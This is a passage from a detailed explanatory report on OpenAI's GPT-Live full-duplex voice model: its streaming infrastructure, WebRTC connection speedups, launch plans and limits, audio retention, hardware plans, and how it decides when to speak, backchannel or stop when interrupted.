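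Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was fast, though, responding in 0.57 seconds in Thinking Machines' test, only 0.17 seconds slower than the full-duplex model. (The slower Gemini in Nvidia's tests was an earlier version.) By mid-2026, a short delay alone no longer set full-duplex systems apart. Their clearer advantage was in how they behaved while someone was already talking.

OpenAI's model for developers, GPT-Realtime-2, came out in May and was also turn-based. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model in Alibaba's series. Most full-duplex models were research systems or specialised tools. GPT-Live combined full duplex with a strong reasoning model, as TML-Interaction-Small had, and made the combination available to a mass audience.

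### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not published GPT-Live's architecture, size or training data. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* listed all three as undisclosed in July 2026, along with the model's latency and knowledge cutoff. The systems above show how such a model can be built, but they are not evidence of how OpenAI built GPT-Live.

OpenAI says that GPT-Live processes sound continuously, chooses its next action many times per second, and passes harder work to a separate model. Moshi's 12.5 frames per second would fit that description, and TML-Interaction-Small's five micro-turns per second might too. The description leaves open whether GPT-Live keeps separate streams for the two speakers, writes text alongside its speech, or was converted from a turn-based model. OpenAI's engineers have said more about the software and networks that carry sound to and from the model.

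## Building a system that never stops the audio, the first half of 2026

A model that listens while it speaks must receive and send audio without interruption. ChatGPT's older voice system streamed audio over the network but passed it to the model one turn at a time. Uberti and Malkani write that OpenAI took six months to build a replacement. Their August 2026 account, the main public source on the new system, gives few absolute figures but describes what failed in some detail.

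### Every frame has a deadline

In a full-duplex system, each frame of audio has its own deadline. When a frame misses it, the phone has nothing to play, and the user may hear a gap in the middle of a word. Small delays matter less in a turn-based voice model, where they only make the reply slightly late, and nobody notices if a text chatbot starts its answer 50 milliseconds late.

Small delays can also pile up. OpenAI has not published the length of GPT-Live's audio frames, so suppose they last 80 milliseconds, as Moshi's do, and that one overloaded component needs 84 milliseconds for each. Every frame then falls 4 milliseconds further behind schedule, and a minute contains 750 frames:

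750 frames × 4 milliseconds = 3,000 milliseconds

If a component runs 5% too slowly, the voice is three seconds late after one minute. A turn-based system could catch up while the user was thinking, but a full-duplex system can't, because it has to process silence too.

Each conversation also occupies hardware until it ends. In an interview for InfoQ's *OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction* (2026), Uberti said that every session reserves capacity on one particular instance, or running copy, of the voice model.

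### A fast path for sound

OpenAI's engineers decided early to separate the sound from everything else. The live path runs only the software that carries the sound and the loop in which the voice model processes it. Searches, other tools and the saving of the conversation run elsewhere and exchange messages with the live path without making it wait, so a slow web search delays its own result but can't interrupt the voice. The separation also lets developers change an application's tools or rules without touching the code that moves the sound. Uberti told InfoQ that, as a result, the engineers needed special design work to reach the stronger text model quickly and to supply voice data to OpenAI's safety systems.

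Sound travels between the user's device and OpenAI over WebRTC, an open standard that browsers and apps use for live calls. *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale* (Zhang and McDonald, 2026), published two months before GPT-Live's launch, describes how OpenAI had rebuilt this part of its network. The user's packets enter at a nearby relay, which forwards them, still encrypted, to a server that Zhang and McDonald call a transceiver. The transceiver holds the encryption keys and converts the sound into a simpler format for the systems behind it. The relay can route even the first packet because the transceiver has embedded its address in an identifier that the user's device repeats. For GPT-Live, OpenAI extended the stream to the model.

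WebRTC copes well with poor connections. If packets arrive late, it can stretch the sound slightly to cover the gap, then speed up playback until it catches up. It also includes echo cancellation, which matters more when the model listens while it speaks. Uberti saw promise in newer alternatives, but said they so far replace only WebRTC's packet transport, not these other features.

OpenAI also rewrote the software on the live path. The old version used Python's asyncio library, which runs many tasks on one thread, so a task that runs too long delays the others. BlogGeek.me's *OpenAI just changed how Voice AI is built*, based on a long conversation with Uberti, reports that Python could not meet the 10-millisecond timing that live sound requires. The new version uses Go, a language designed for running many tasks at once.

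After the rewrite, only 5% of frames took longer to deliver than the old system's median time, compared with half before. OpenAI didn't publish that time. At Moshi's rate of 12.5 frames per second, the change would cut the number of these slower frames from about six per second to fewer than one. Some of the gain may come from better design rather than from Go itself, since the engineers replaced the whole implementation.

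### Moving a live conversation to another instance

A conversation can outlast the instance it started on. OpenAI starts and stops instances as demand changes, and a long call can also fill the model's context, the limited amount of past conversation it can use.

Shortening the context, which engineers call compaction, sounds simple: replace the first half-hour with a summary and carry on. The difficulty lies in how such models store the past. In each layer of the network, the model computes a key *k* and a value *v* for every token. To process a new token *t*, it computes a query *q* and compares it with the keys of all tokens so far. The result is a weighted sum of their values:

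outputₜ = wₜ₁v₁ + wₜ₂v₂ + … + wₜₜvₜ

The weights add up to 1, and a token gets a larger weight when its key matches the query more closely. Past keys and values don't change as the conversation grows, so the server keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them for every frame.

But in every layer above the first, the model computes a token's key and value from the output of the layer below, which mixes in information from all earlier tokens. If a summary replaces the first half-hour, the keys and values stored for the rest of the conversation become invalid, even though those words haven't changed. The server would have to run the whole shortened context through the model again, a step called prefill, and the user would hear silence in the meantime.

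OpenAI avoids the silence by preparing a second instance while the first keeps talking:

1. The system takes a snapshot of the conversation and shortens it.
2. The second instance processes the shortened version and builds a new KV cache.
3. It catches up on what the user and the model have said since the snapshot.
4. Both instances process the incoming sound in parallel.
5. Once the second instance is fully ready, the system switches the conversation over to it.

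When OpenAI wants to shut an instance down, it uses the same procedure without the shortening. The drawback is that one conversation briefly occupies two instances of the voice model.

OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, a guide for outside developers, gives figures for the API version, which may differ from those in ChatGPT. The context holds 128,000 tokens, including sound. The system summarises older parts of the conversation in the background and starts a replacement once the context is more than 90% full, at about 115,000 tokens. The replacement receives the developer's original instructions (up to 16,384 tokens) and up to 8,192 tokens of history, made up of recent messages and, if one is ready, a summary of older ones. The instructions and history together fill at most about 19% of the context.

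So even if the user hears no break, the new instance has access to much less of the conversation. The guide warns that older details may be lost, and advises developers to store important facts and confirmed actions in their own software. If the history is only text, as the guide's description suggests, the new instance also loses the sound of the earlier conversation, such as how the user pronounced a name. Uberti and Malkani give no measurements of how well GPT-Live performs across a hand-over.

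### Starting a call in one round trip

According to BlogGeek.me, Uberti wanted calls to start faster because a slow connection can lose the user's first words. Those words matter most because the model has no earlier conversation to help it guess what it missed.

WebRTC is slow to connect because it stacks several older protocols, and each has to complete its own opening exchange before the next can begin. Uberti and Hancke (2026), in *WebRTC Abridged Roundtrip Protocol (WARP)*, count six round trips before a connection can carry both sound and data. A round trip is the time it takes to send a packet to the server and get a reply. When WebRTC mostly connected people with one another, few noticed the delay, because the caller was waiting for someone to pick up anyway. The delay is more noticeable with a server, which answers immediately.

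WARP combines three changes, and each removes a specific part of the wait:

- SCTP, the protocol that carries data such as transcripts, has its own defence against attackers who flood a server with fake connections. WebRTC's encryption already provides this protection. A change called SNAP drops the redundant check and moves the remaining settings into the first exchange, saving two round trips.
- DTLS, the protocol that sets up encryption, normally waits until ICE, another protocol, has found a working route. A change called SPED packs the encryption messages into the packets that test the route, saving one round trip.
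- The newer version of DTLS, 1.3, needs one round trip fewer than version 1.2.

That leaves two round trips. Uberti and Malkani's figure of one also depends on Instant Connect, a separate technique for signalling, the opening exchange in which the device and the server agree on the call's settings. The next table assumes that each round trip takes 80 milliseconds.

| Step | Standard WebRTC | With WARP | With WARP and Instant Connect |
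| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signalling | 1 | 1 | done in advance |
| Finding a route (ICE) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Encryption (DTLS) | 2 | combined with ICE | combined with ICE |
| Data connection (SCTP) | 2 | combined with signalling | done in advance |
| Total round trips | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Total time | 480 ms | 160 ms | 80 ms |

WARP alone saves 320 milliseconds, and the two techniques together save 400, twice the typical gap between human speakers. Sound alone needs only the first four of the six round trips, so the gain is smaller, with the wait falling from 320 milliseconds to 80. These figures exclude the time the servers need to prepare the model.

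Real networks lose packets, which can make the savings much larger. Each protocol waits a fixed time before resending a lost message, typically 400 milliseconds for DTLS, at least 500 for ICE and one second for SCTP. A single loss can therefore add more delay than all six round trips in the example. WARP sends fewer messages, so fewer can be lost. In one production system, which Uberti and Hancke don't name, WARP saved about four round trips at the median, as expected, but about 12 at the 95th percentile, or almost a second at 80 milliseconds per round trip.

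With Instant Connect, the device and server agree on the settings before the user presses the button, so the user doesn't have to wait for signalling. The server reserves nothing in advance and creates the session when the first packet of the call arrives. Uberti rejected the alternative of keeping a connection open for everyone who might want to talk, which would have meant "a million idle peer connections". The device also starts the ordinary signalling when the call begins, so it can fall back on the normal method without losing time if the prepared settings are out of date.

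WARP was still at an early stage outside OpenAI. Uberti and Hancke, who works at Meta, submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, in July 2026. BlogGeek.me (2026) reported in August that Chrome used DTLS 1.3 by default and offered SNAP as a trial, but no browser enabled SPED by default. Microsoft's *WebRTC Data Channel* lists a SNAP trial that ends on 17 November 2026. People who used ChatGPT Voice in a browser therefore probably got only part of the benefit at first. OpenAI has since opened WARP to developers through its API.

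### Turning overlapping speech into a transcript

The live conversation has no fixed turns, but much of ChatGPT depends on them. The chat window shows separate messages from the user and the assistant, and some of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems also require messages as input. A server therefore has to divide the conversation into turns, outside the path that carries the live audio.

It works from fragments of text with start and end times. In an example from the developers' guide, a caller says "I'd like", the assistant says "Sure", and the caller goes on "to change my booking". If the server listed the fragments in order, the transcript would contain three messages, two of them half-sentences. The guide recommends keeping the caller's words together in one bubble, which keeps growing while the "Sure" appears separately.

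When the assistant says "Sure", however, it isn't yet clear whether a full answer will follow, in which case "Sure" would be the start of a new message. In ChatGPT, the server estimates whose turn it is from the words and their timing. It treats the newest message as provisional, so the text, timing and speaker can still change. Once one speaker has held the turn for long enough, the server makes the message final. A brief "mm hmm" from the assistant usually doesn't become a message, but a substantial interjection often does. When the user speaks in the middle of an answer, the server tries to keep the displayed answer in one piece.

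If the server finalises messages too early, the history breaks into fragments in an unreliable order, but if it waits too long, the transcript lags behind the speech. OpenAI therefore keeps a provisional record for the chat window, which can correct a message already on the screen, and a final one for the analytics systems, which need a version that won't change.

The old turn detector had to make much the same guess, and when it was wrong, the voice interrupted the user. Now a wrong guess makes the transcript untidy for a moment. The server can also wait for the next few words before it decides, which a turn detector could do only by making the user wait.

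### The silent test

Before releasing GPT-Live to the public, OpenAI tested it on a small but growing share of real ChatGPT Voice sessions. Advanced Voice Mode answered the users as usual, while GPT-Live received the same audio and produced output that OpenAI discarded. The test system had no access to users' credentials and could not change anything in their accounts. Uberti and Malkani don't mention whether the users knew about the test.

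The test could show how the servers behaved under real traffic. It was much less useful for judging how well GPT-Live converses, because the users were responding to Advanced Voice Mode, not to GPT-Live's backchannels or interruptions.

The servers had several problems that earlier tests with artificial speech had missed. OpenAI had estimated capacity mainly from its graphics processors, which run the model. But thousands of open calls also put a constant load on ordinary processors, queues and network links. One supporting component reached its limit earlier than predicted, so requests for the model piled up and delays grew. OpenAI then began to measure capacity as the number of simultaneous conversations the system can sustain with every frame on time.

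Distance caused further delays. Uberti told InfoQ that in some regions, the GPUs were in a different place from the CPUs that supplied them with audio. Moving the model closer to users helped, but every other service on the route could add delay. OpenAI started to check each new version of the model together with the capacity available in each region, and to break down delays by user location.

Other faults appeared only over the course of real conversations:

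- Long sessions put pressure on memory and on the systems that save the conversation.
- When users lost their connection and came back, the system had to compact and restore the conversation.
- When users simply hung up, parts of the system sometimes shut down in the wrong order.

Short load tests had rarely revealed these faults, since their artificial sessions ended before much could accumulate.

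OpenAI's monitoring had weaknesses too. Some measurements combined different causes of delay, and averages hid individual instances that were working badly. Sometimes the live system's settings no longer matched those the engineers had tested. The company added more detailed measurements, compared settings against versions known to work, and made it possible to switch off one faulty part quickly. Uberti said the problems led to specific fixes, which the team checked against real traffic. The account doesn't give the delays before and after the fixes, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

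### GPT-Bidi-1 in the app, June 2026

Some users found a new voice model in ChatGPT before OpenAI announced one. On 16 June 2026, TestingCatalog (2026), a website that tracks unreleased features in AI products, reported references to "GPT-Bidi-1" in ChatGPT's web and mobile versions. "Bidi" is short for bidirectional. A week later, TestingCatalog (2026) found "Bidi 1" next to the standard and advanced modes in some users' settings and tested it. The model said a short "okay" when the speaker slowed down, and no longer jumped in during long pauses. When the tester interrupted its count to ten and asked it to count backwards, it did so immediately.

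Android Authority's *ChatGPT leak reveals new Bidi 1 voice model* (2026) repeated these findings from TestingCatalog, so it does not independently confirm them. Bidi 1 was probably GPT-Live under a working name, given its behaviour and the date. TestingCatalog expected a release that same week, but OpenAI launched GPT-Live about two weeks later, on 8 July.

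## What OpenAI released on 8 July 2026

On Wednesday 8 July, OpenAI began rolling out two versions of its new voice model, GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini. Both ran in the iPhone and Android apps and on ChatGPT's website, and Thurrott (2026) expected all free and paying users to have access within a few days. Users started the new model by tapping the Voice button in an ordinary chat, whereas the people who found Bidi 1 had needed to search the settings. The model's replies appeared as text while it spoke.

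### Versions, levels and limits

GPT-Live-1 became the default for Go, Plus and Pro subscribers, and GPT-Live-1 mini became the default for free users. Neither version worked in Business, Enterprise or Edu workspaces at launch, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

Users could also choose how much thought went into an answer. Instant gave fast replies, while Medium and High took longer because they used a reasoning version of GPT-5.5 in the background. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say which plans had which levels. eesel AI's *GPT-Live pricing*, a guide on a software vendor's blog, says the voice is equally good on every paid plan, starting at $8 a month, and lists smarter background reasoning and more usage as the benefits of Plus and Pro. In OpenAI's published test results, the mini version appears only with the fast background model. So free users probably had no choice of level,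 and Go subscribers may have had less choice than other subscribers.

The release notes for 8 July don't give usage limits in hours, and eesel AI's guide describes them only in general terms. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), a guide to the free plan from August, notes that OpenAI doesn't publish exact limits for free accounts.

On 9 September, OpenAI replaced the limits with daily allowances in hours. OpenAI said in the announcement that Plus and Pro subscribers had until then switched to the mini version after reaching a limit. This seems to conflict with eesel AI's description of Pro as unlimited, but OpenAI was already selling a cheaper plan called Pro Lite in July, and the limit may have applied only to that plan.

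| Plan | Default model on 8 July | Use allowed at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | GPT-Live-1 mini | limited, amount not published |
| Go | GPT-Live-1 | "expanded", according to eesel AI |
| Plus | GPT-Live-1 | "expanded", then the mini version |
| Pro | GPT-Live-1 | "unlimited" unless abused, but with a switch to the mini version for at least some users |
| Business, Enterprise, Edu | none | none |

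### New and familiar features

Live translation probably gained the most from full duplex. A turn-based model can translate too, but the speaker has to stop after each passage and wait for the translation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new GPT-Live lets ChatGPT listen and speak at the same time* describes a press demonstration in which GPT-Live translated aloud while the presenter was still talking, much as a conference interpreter does. TechRadar, which also saw the feature, called it useful. But a demonstration by the developer is weak evidence of how well the translation works on a noisy street or between languages OpenAI didn't pick.

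OpenAI's staff also used the phrase "Hey Chat" in the demonstration. The Next Web calls this a wake word, which is a phrase that starts a conversation, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention one. GPT-Live can stay quiet on request, so the phrase may only have been the agreed signal for it to speak again in a conversation that was already running.

Some answers, such as those about the weather, share prices or sports results, now came with a card on the screen. This is a sensible addition to a voice product, since a week's forecast is quicker to read than to hear.

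OpenAI also remastered ChatGPT's nine voices for the new model. They have names such as Arbor, Juniper and Vale, and OpenAI briefly describes each one's character. It calls Cove "composed and direct" and Maple "cheerful and candid".

GPT-Live kept web search, images and memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier chats) from the older voice modes. Users could also type or add a picture during a spoken conversation.

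OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about whether GPT-Live supported file uploads at launch. The launch announcement lists file uploads as something ChatGPT Voice "continues to support", but the release notes for 8 July mention only text and images, and those for 7 August present file uploads as new to GPT-Live. The announcement may have been describing ChatGPT Voice as a whole, including the older modes. GPT-Live probably did not support file uploads until August.

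### What was missing

At launch, GPT-Live did not support live video or screen sharing, although OpenAI promised both "soon". With Advanced Voice Mode, eligible subscribers could point a phone's camera at something, or share the phone's screen, and talk about it.

That was the main reason for keeping Advanced Voice Mode available. OpenAI also kept Standard Voice Mode, the old chain of three models. It gave no separate reason for doing so, but users had protested when it tried to retire that mode in 2025. In the mid-November version of its help page *ChatGPT Voice*, OpenAI announced that both modes will retire on 11 December 2026 and still listed video and screen sharing as unavailable in GPT-Live.

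According to Thurrott, GPT-Live also lacked connected apps and plugins, which let ChatGPT read and act on information in other services, such as a user's email or calendar. It could therefore discuss next week's appointments only if the user had mentioned them in that conversation or an earlier one. It did not work in Projects, ChatGPT's folders for related chats and files, until August.

OpenAI said it would bring both versions to the API soon, and outside developers could fill in a form to be notified. Until then, developers who wanted an OpenAI voice model had to use a turn-based one such as GPT-Realtime-2.

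OpenAI optimised GPT-Live for some of the most popular languages in ChatGPT, and warned that in others it might have a foreign accent or gaps in fluency. OpenAI didn't name the weaker languages in its announcement. Live translation into them presumably had the same problems.

### Why OpenAI invested in voice

Voice had been a neglected part of ChatGPT, but at the press briefing OpenAI presented it as central to its plans. Axios reported that Atty Eleti, who leads the product, thought voice could in time become "kind of the primary interface to computing", which people would also use to manage long, complicated tasks carried out by AI agents.

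On 8 July, GPT-Live was still far from being a main interface to computing. Such an interface has to be able to operate other software, and without connected apps GPT-Live could do little outside the conversation. But its design does suit the plan. An agent may need twenty minutes for a task, and a voice model that can keep talking while another model works is more practical for supervising it than one that falls silent until the work is done.

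The other reason was cost. Voice usually takes more tokens than text and is more expensive to run. OpenAI told reporters that running costs had fallen enough to offer voice to free users from the first day. It gave no figures, and free users got the smaller model with a usage limit, so it isn't clear that OpenAI could have afforded to give everyone the full GPT-Live-1.

A later price gives some idea of the amounts involved. In November, OpenAI charged some large companies $0.05 per minute for voice conversations in ChatGPT, or $3 an hour. At the same time, the $100-a-month Pro plan allowed 15 hours a day. A subscriber who used all of it would receive:

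15 hours × 60 minutes × $0.05 = $45 of conversation per day

The monthly fee would be used up in less than three days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its price, but a plan like this still covers its costs only if most subscribers talk for a small fraction of the time they are allowed.

### The 150 million users

OpenAI said in its announcement that more than 150 million people a week "talk to ChatGPT using features like Voice and Dictation". That figure includes Dictation users, so it is not the number of people who have spoken conversations with ChatGPT. Dictation turns a recording into text, which the user can edit and send like a typed message, and ChatGPT normally replies in text. Dictation uses a different model from GPT-Live, and OpenAI had updated that model separately on 26 June.

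OpenAI hasn't published how many of these people use each feature. The audience for voice conversation could be anywhere from well under 75 million to close to the full figure, depending on how many people only dictate. The figure also predates the launch, so it shows how many people OpenAI might reach with GPT-Live rather than how many chose it.

### Stored recordings and training

ChatGPT keeps the audio of a conversation for 30 days. Axios reports that this is for context and memory, and that users can delete or export their data at any time. According to the November version of the help page, OpenAI stores the audio clips with the transcript in the user's chat history. If the user deletes the chat, OpenAI deletes the clips within 30 days, unless it needs them for security, safety or legal reasons. Archiving a chat only removes it from the sidebar.

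Deleting a chat may not remove the audio much sooner than the 30 days after which clips normally expire. Deletion matters more for the transcript, which otherwise stays in the chat history. In Standard Voice Mode, OpenAI deletes the audio as soon as it has been transcribed, unless the user has agreed to share recordings for training. People who don't want their voice stored will lose that option when OpenAI retires the mode.

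OpenAI has different training rules for voice recordings and their transcripts. Axios reported that OpenAI trains on voice conversations only if the user opts in, but according to the help page, this applies only to the recordings. A more general setting, "Improve the model for everyone", covers the transcripts. If that setting is on, OpenAI may train on the transcripts, depending on the user's plan, even if the user hasn't chosen to share recordings.

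People at OpenAI may also review shared recordings, for example to find out where ChatGPT misheard something. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in a clip before training on it. Users can stop sharing at any time, but OpenAI may keep using clips it has already separated from their accounts.

### The planned device

OpenAI wants voice to become a main way of using computers, which gives it a reason to build a device for it. The company said at the briefing that it had no hardware news, but its plans were already partly public. In May 2025 it had acquired io, the company of Apple's former design chief Jony Ive. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in January 2026 that the first device was "on track" to be unveiled in the second half of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed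 Device Delayed to 2027* (2026) cites a court filing in which OpenAI said it would not ship the device before the end of February 2027.

Six days after the GPT-Live launch, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's first hardware device would be a smart speaker without a screen. According to Horne's summary of the report, *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (2026), people can move the speaker around the home, and it may use cameras, sensors and personal data to act without being asked. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026) adds that it will be doughnut-shaped, about the size of a hockey puck, with moving parts and a price between $300 and $400. These details come from leaks, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed them.

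OpenAI also hasn't said that the speaker will run GPT-Live, though a full-duplex model would suit it. The current version would need some work first. Its visual cards need a screen, and according to the help page, GPT-Live is designed mainly for one-on-one conversation and may respond when people are talking to each other, which would happen often in a family kitchen.

Within days of the GPT-Live launch, Apple sued OpenAI, accusing it of using former Apple employees to obtain trade secrets about hardware. OpenAI denies this. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI hardware timeline reportedly unchanged after Apple trade secret theft lawsuit* (2026) reported that OpenAI still planned to unveil its hardware device in 2026 and release it in 2027.

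On 14 October the judge, Edward Davila, said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against the use of Apple's information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Such an order would not ban the speaker. The same day, Mendes (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* that OpenAI had voluntarily agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues. An injunction might therefore change little in practice, unless the speaker's design turns out to depend on that information.

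Later that month the court ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices, as AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported on 28 October. As of early December there are no reports that OpenAI has unveiled the speaker. It has less than four weeks left to meet the timetable Lehane gave in January.

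## How GPT-Live decides when to speak, wait or interrupt

According to OpenAI, GPT-Live's voice model chooses many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. Unlike Advanced Voice Mode, GPT-Live has no separate turn detector in the audio path. The model still uses silence as a cue, but can weigh it together with the words and tone that came before.

Each decision to speak, wait or interrupt commits GPT-Live for only a fraction of a second. In a system with a separate turn detector, if the detector mistakes a pause for the end of a turn, the large model starts a full answer to half a question. GPT-Live can make the same mistake, but it keeps receiving the user's speech and can stop talking almost at once. It can also start speaking during a silence. When Agora's engineers asked for a reminder in 40 seconds, GPT-Live usually gave it, while the older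 modes failed completely.

OpenAI hasn't explained how the model represents these choices. They may be explicit labels, or they may emerge as the model generates speech or silence frame by frame, as in Moshi. The version for outside developers still supports turn detection for those who have built their software around explicit turns, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

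### An invented conversation, moment by moment

In this invented example, a user is planning a dinner. The delays are roughly those Agora measured on a phone, where GPT-Live took 1.1 seconds to start a reply and 1.4 seconds to stop when interrupted, while Advanced Voice Mode took 1.3 and 0.9 seconds. The last column assumes a turn detector that waits for half a second of silence. Each entry in that column is separate from the others, because the two conversations would soon diverge.

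| Time | What happens | GPT-Live's choice | A turn-based system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2.0 s | The user says "I'm cooking for six on Friday, and" | Keep listening | Waits for silence |
| 2.0–3.6 s | The user stops to think | Keep listening, since "and" suggests more to come | Ends the turn at 2.5 s and starts proposing menus at 3.3 s |
| 3.6–5.2 s | The user goes on: "two of them don't eat meat" | Say "mhmm" after "meat" and keep listening | Breaks off its proposal and listens again |
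| 5.2–6.8 s | The user asks "What should I make?" | Keep listening to the end of the question | Waits for silence |
| 7.9 s | The user has been silent for 1.1 s | Speak: suggest a mushroom risotto and explain the recipe | Starts its answer at 8.1 s |
| 10.0 s | Someone talks on the television | Keep speaking | Probably stops |
| 11.5 s | The user murmurs "mm-hm" | Keep speaking | May treat this as a new turn and change the subject |
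| 13.0 s | The user says "Wait, one of them can't have dairy" | Stop, at about 14.4 s, and listen | Stops at about 13.9 s |
| 20.0 s | The user asks if the market is open on Friday | Call a tool and say "let me check" | Goes silent while it searches |

The turn-based system does better at 13.0 seconds, when it stops half a second sooner than GPT-Live. It is faster because it stops for almost any voice, including one on the television. GPT-Live makes the right choice every time in this example, but in practice it can get any of these choices wrong.

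### Waiting while the user thinks

When a user falls silent, the model has to judge whether they are pausing mid-thought or have finished their turn. If it mistakes a pause for the end, it starts talking just as the user resumes. The opposite mistake leaves a silence, and the user may wonder if the connection has failed and repeat the question.

Long pauses are especially risky, because the model has to choose correctly many times in a row. OpenAI hasn't said how many choices GPT-Live makes per second. Suppose it makes ten, and that each one during a pause has a 1% chance of wrongly starting to speak. The chance of staying silent throughout is then:

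Pause of 1.2 seconds: 0.99¹² ≈ 89%

Pause of 5 seconds: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60%

The real risk won't follow this formula exactly, because consecutive choices rest on nearly the same evidence. It may also rise as the silence grows, since a long silence often means that the speaker has finished. The November version of OpenAI's help page, which covers the updated GPT-Live-1.1, still lists long pauses as a cause of interruptions.

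How long the model should wait also depends on the situation. OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompting GPT-Live*, includes sample instructions for a Hindi tutor, which should wait through a beginner's long pauses, false starts and self-corrections without finishing the learner's phrase. The same patience would annoy a user who has only asked an assistant for the time.

### Staying silent on request

Users can also ask GPT-Live to stay silent until they want an answer, for instance while they rehearse a talk. A complete question followed by a long silence normally invites a reply, but during a rehearsal it may be part of the talk. The model has to distinguish "So what went wrong?", which the speaker will answer, from "So what did you think?", which is a request for feedback. It can err by answering a rhetorical question or by staying silent when the user has finished and wants a response.

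This would have been difficult for a turn-based model, which normally has to reply whenever the detector ends a turn, even if only with "Okay, I'm listening."

GPT-Live doesn't always stay silent when asked. OpenAI suggests making the request at the start of the conversation, and warns that long pauses or other sounds may still trigger a response. If an assistant must stay silent while it looks something up, OpenAI advises developers to control playback in their own software, because instructing the model doesn't guarantee silence.

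### Backchannels

A backchannel such as "mhmm" has to be brief and come at a suitable moment, often the end of a phrase. If it comes too early or lasts too long, it sounds like an attempt to take over. Too many backchannels make the listener seem impatient, but with none on a voice call, the speaker may wonder if anyone is there.

The choice of word matters too, because a pupil explaining a wrong answer may take a tutor's "yeah" as confirmation. OpenAI's sample instructions for a fractions tutor therefore specify an occasional quiet "mm-hm" that gives no hint about whether the answer is correct. The instructions for a fitness coach specify about eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute. Developers can give these instructions to the API version. They show the range that OpenAI considers useful, but not how often GPT-Live makes such sounds in ChatGPT.

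The guide also warns that a rule against all overlapping speech can suppress backchannels. A developer who wants to prevent interruptions has to forbid full answers during the user's turn but still allow these short sounds.

GPT-Live must also recognise the user's backchannels. An "mm-hm" during an explanation means "go on", while "hmm, but" usually introduces an objection. If the model confuses them, it either stops an explanation the user wants to hear or talks over the objection. Agora's engineers noticed that GPT-Live handled their backchannels without losing track of what it was saying, but they didn't measure this.

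### Laughter at remarks that weren't jokes

Laughter can work as a backchannel, but Willison, who had access to GPT-Live for a few weeks before its release, found that it interrupted him to laugh at things he hadn't meant as jokes. He called this "rude and condescending". From his transcripts, he thought one trigger was a question about owls: "where are the owls when they're not, like before dusk?" He went on to ask if they were hiding in holes.

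The question was sincere, but the idea of owls hiding in holes is slightly comic, which may be why the model misread it. A turn-based model could have made the same mistake, but it would have laughed only after he had finished. GPT-Live can make sounds during the user's turn, so its laugh interrupted him.

Willison reported the fault to OpenAI. As far as he could tell, the company made some tweaks, and the laughter became less likely. He doesn't say what OpenAI changed, and we can't tell from his experience how many other users had the problem.

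OpenAI probably wouldn't want to remove such laughter. Its guide for developers includes a recipe for a friend who listens to a funny story and bursts out laughing before the end. That laugh could be almost identical in sound and timing to the one Willison heard, but it would be welcome because the story is funny.

### Stopping when the user interrupts

The model should stop talking when a user says "wait" but not when a user coughs. It can err by talking over someone who is trying to correct it, or by stopping mid-sentence for no good reason.

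In Agora's tests, GPT-Live stopped in all 30 trials in which a recorded voice deliberately interrupted it, and so did the older modes. But GPT-Live talked over the user for about 1.4 seconds before stopping, which was 498 milliseconds longer than Advanced Voice Mode and much longer than most overlaps between people.

In return, GPT-Live almost never stopped by mistake. Agora played 60 sounds that should not count as interruptions, half of them coughs and half background speech. GPT-Live stopped once, for a cough. Advanced Voice Mode stopped 22 times, only twice for coughs, so almost all of the improvement was in ignoring background speech.

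Agora interprets the extra half-second as time spent deciding whether the user meant to interrupt. This is plausible because "wait" and a passing voice may sound alike for the first few hundred milliseconds. But the measurement also includes network delays and sound the phone had already stored for playback, so it is unknown how much of the extra time comes from the model. If Agora is right, GPT-Live still faces a version of the turn detector's old trade-off.

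OpenAI says developers can use instructions to encourage the model to yield, but can't precisely control when it stops. The model also has to identify what the user wants to stop. "Stop talking" applies only to the speech, so any task the backend model is working on continues. "Cancel my booking" is a new task.

### Interrupting the user

OpenAI lists interrupting among GPT-Live's choices, but mostly promises fewer interruptions in its launch announcement. A deliberate interruption can still be useful, for example to tell a user that the museum they are planning a trip around is closed. The model has to make such corrections early enough to save the user time, without breaking their train of thought over minor mistakes.

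The guide suggests telling the model to interrupt only when this "materially improves the exchange", for example to prevent a serious misunderstanding. It also includes instructions for a debating partner who raises an objection as soon as the user's claim is clear, without waiting for a pause. The partner must still stop immediately when the user asks to finish.

A turn-based model interrupts only by accident, but GPT-Live can also interrupt deliberately. Users may find it hard to tell whether it misjudged a pause or had a point it treated as urgent.

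### Other voices in the room

When GPT-Live hears a background voice while it is speaking, it has to decide whether the voice is an attempt to interrupt, which it did very well in Agora's test. It also has to decide whether speech it hears while silent is meant for it.

GPT-Live was worse than the older modes at staying silent when nobody was addressing ChatGPT. In a noisy room, it answered background voices in 4 of 30 ten-second periods, while the older modes never did. The true rate is uncertain with so few trials, but OpenAI warns of the same problem on its help page.

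Ignoring every voice except the first would cause errors too. A user might hand the phone to a friend, whose question would then get no reply. Loudness isn't a reliable guide either, since a television can be louder than a person across the table. The model has to use what people say and how they say it, but a radio presenter's question can sound much like a question to an assistant.

Developers can tell the API version to respond only when someone addresses it or raises a particular topic. For ChatGPT users, OpenAI recommends headphones or a quieter place.

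### Slowing down

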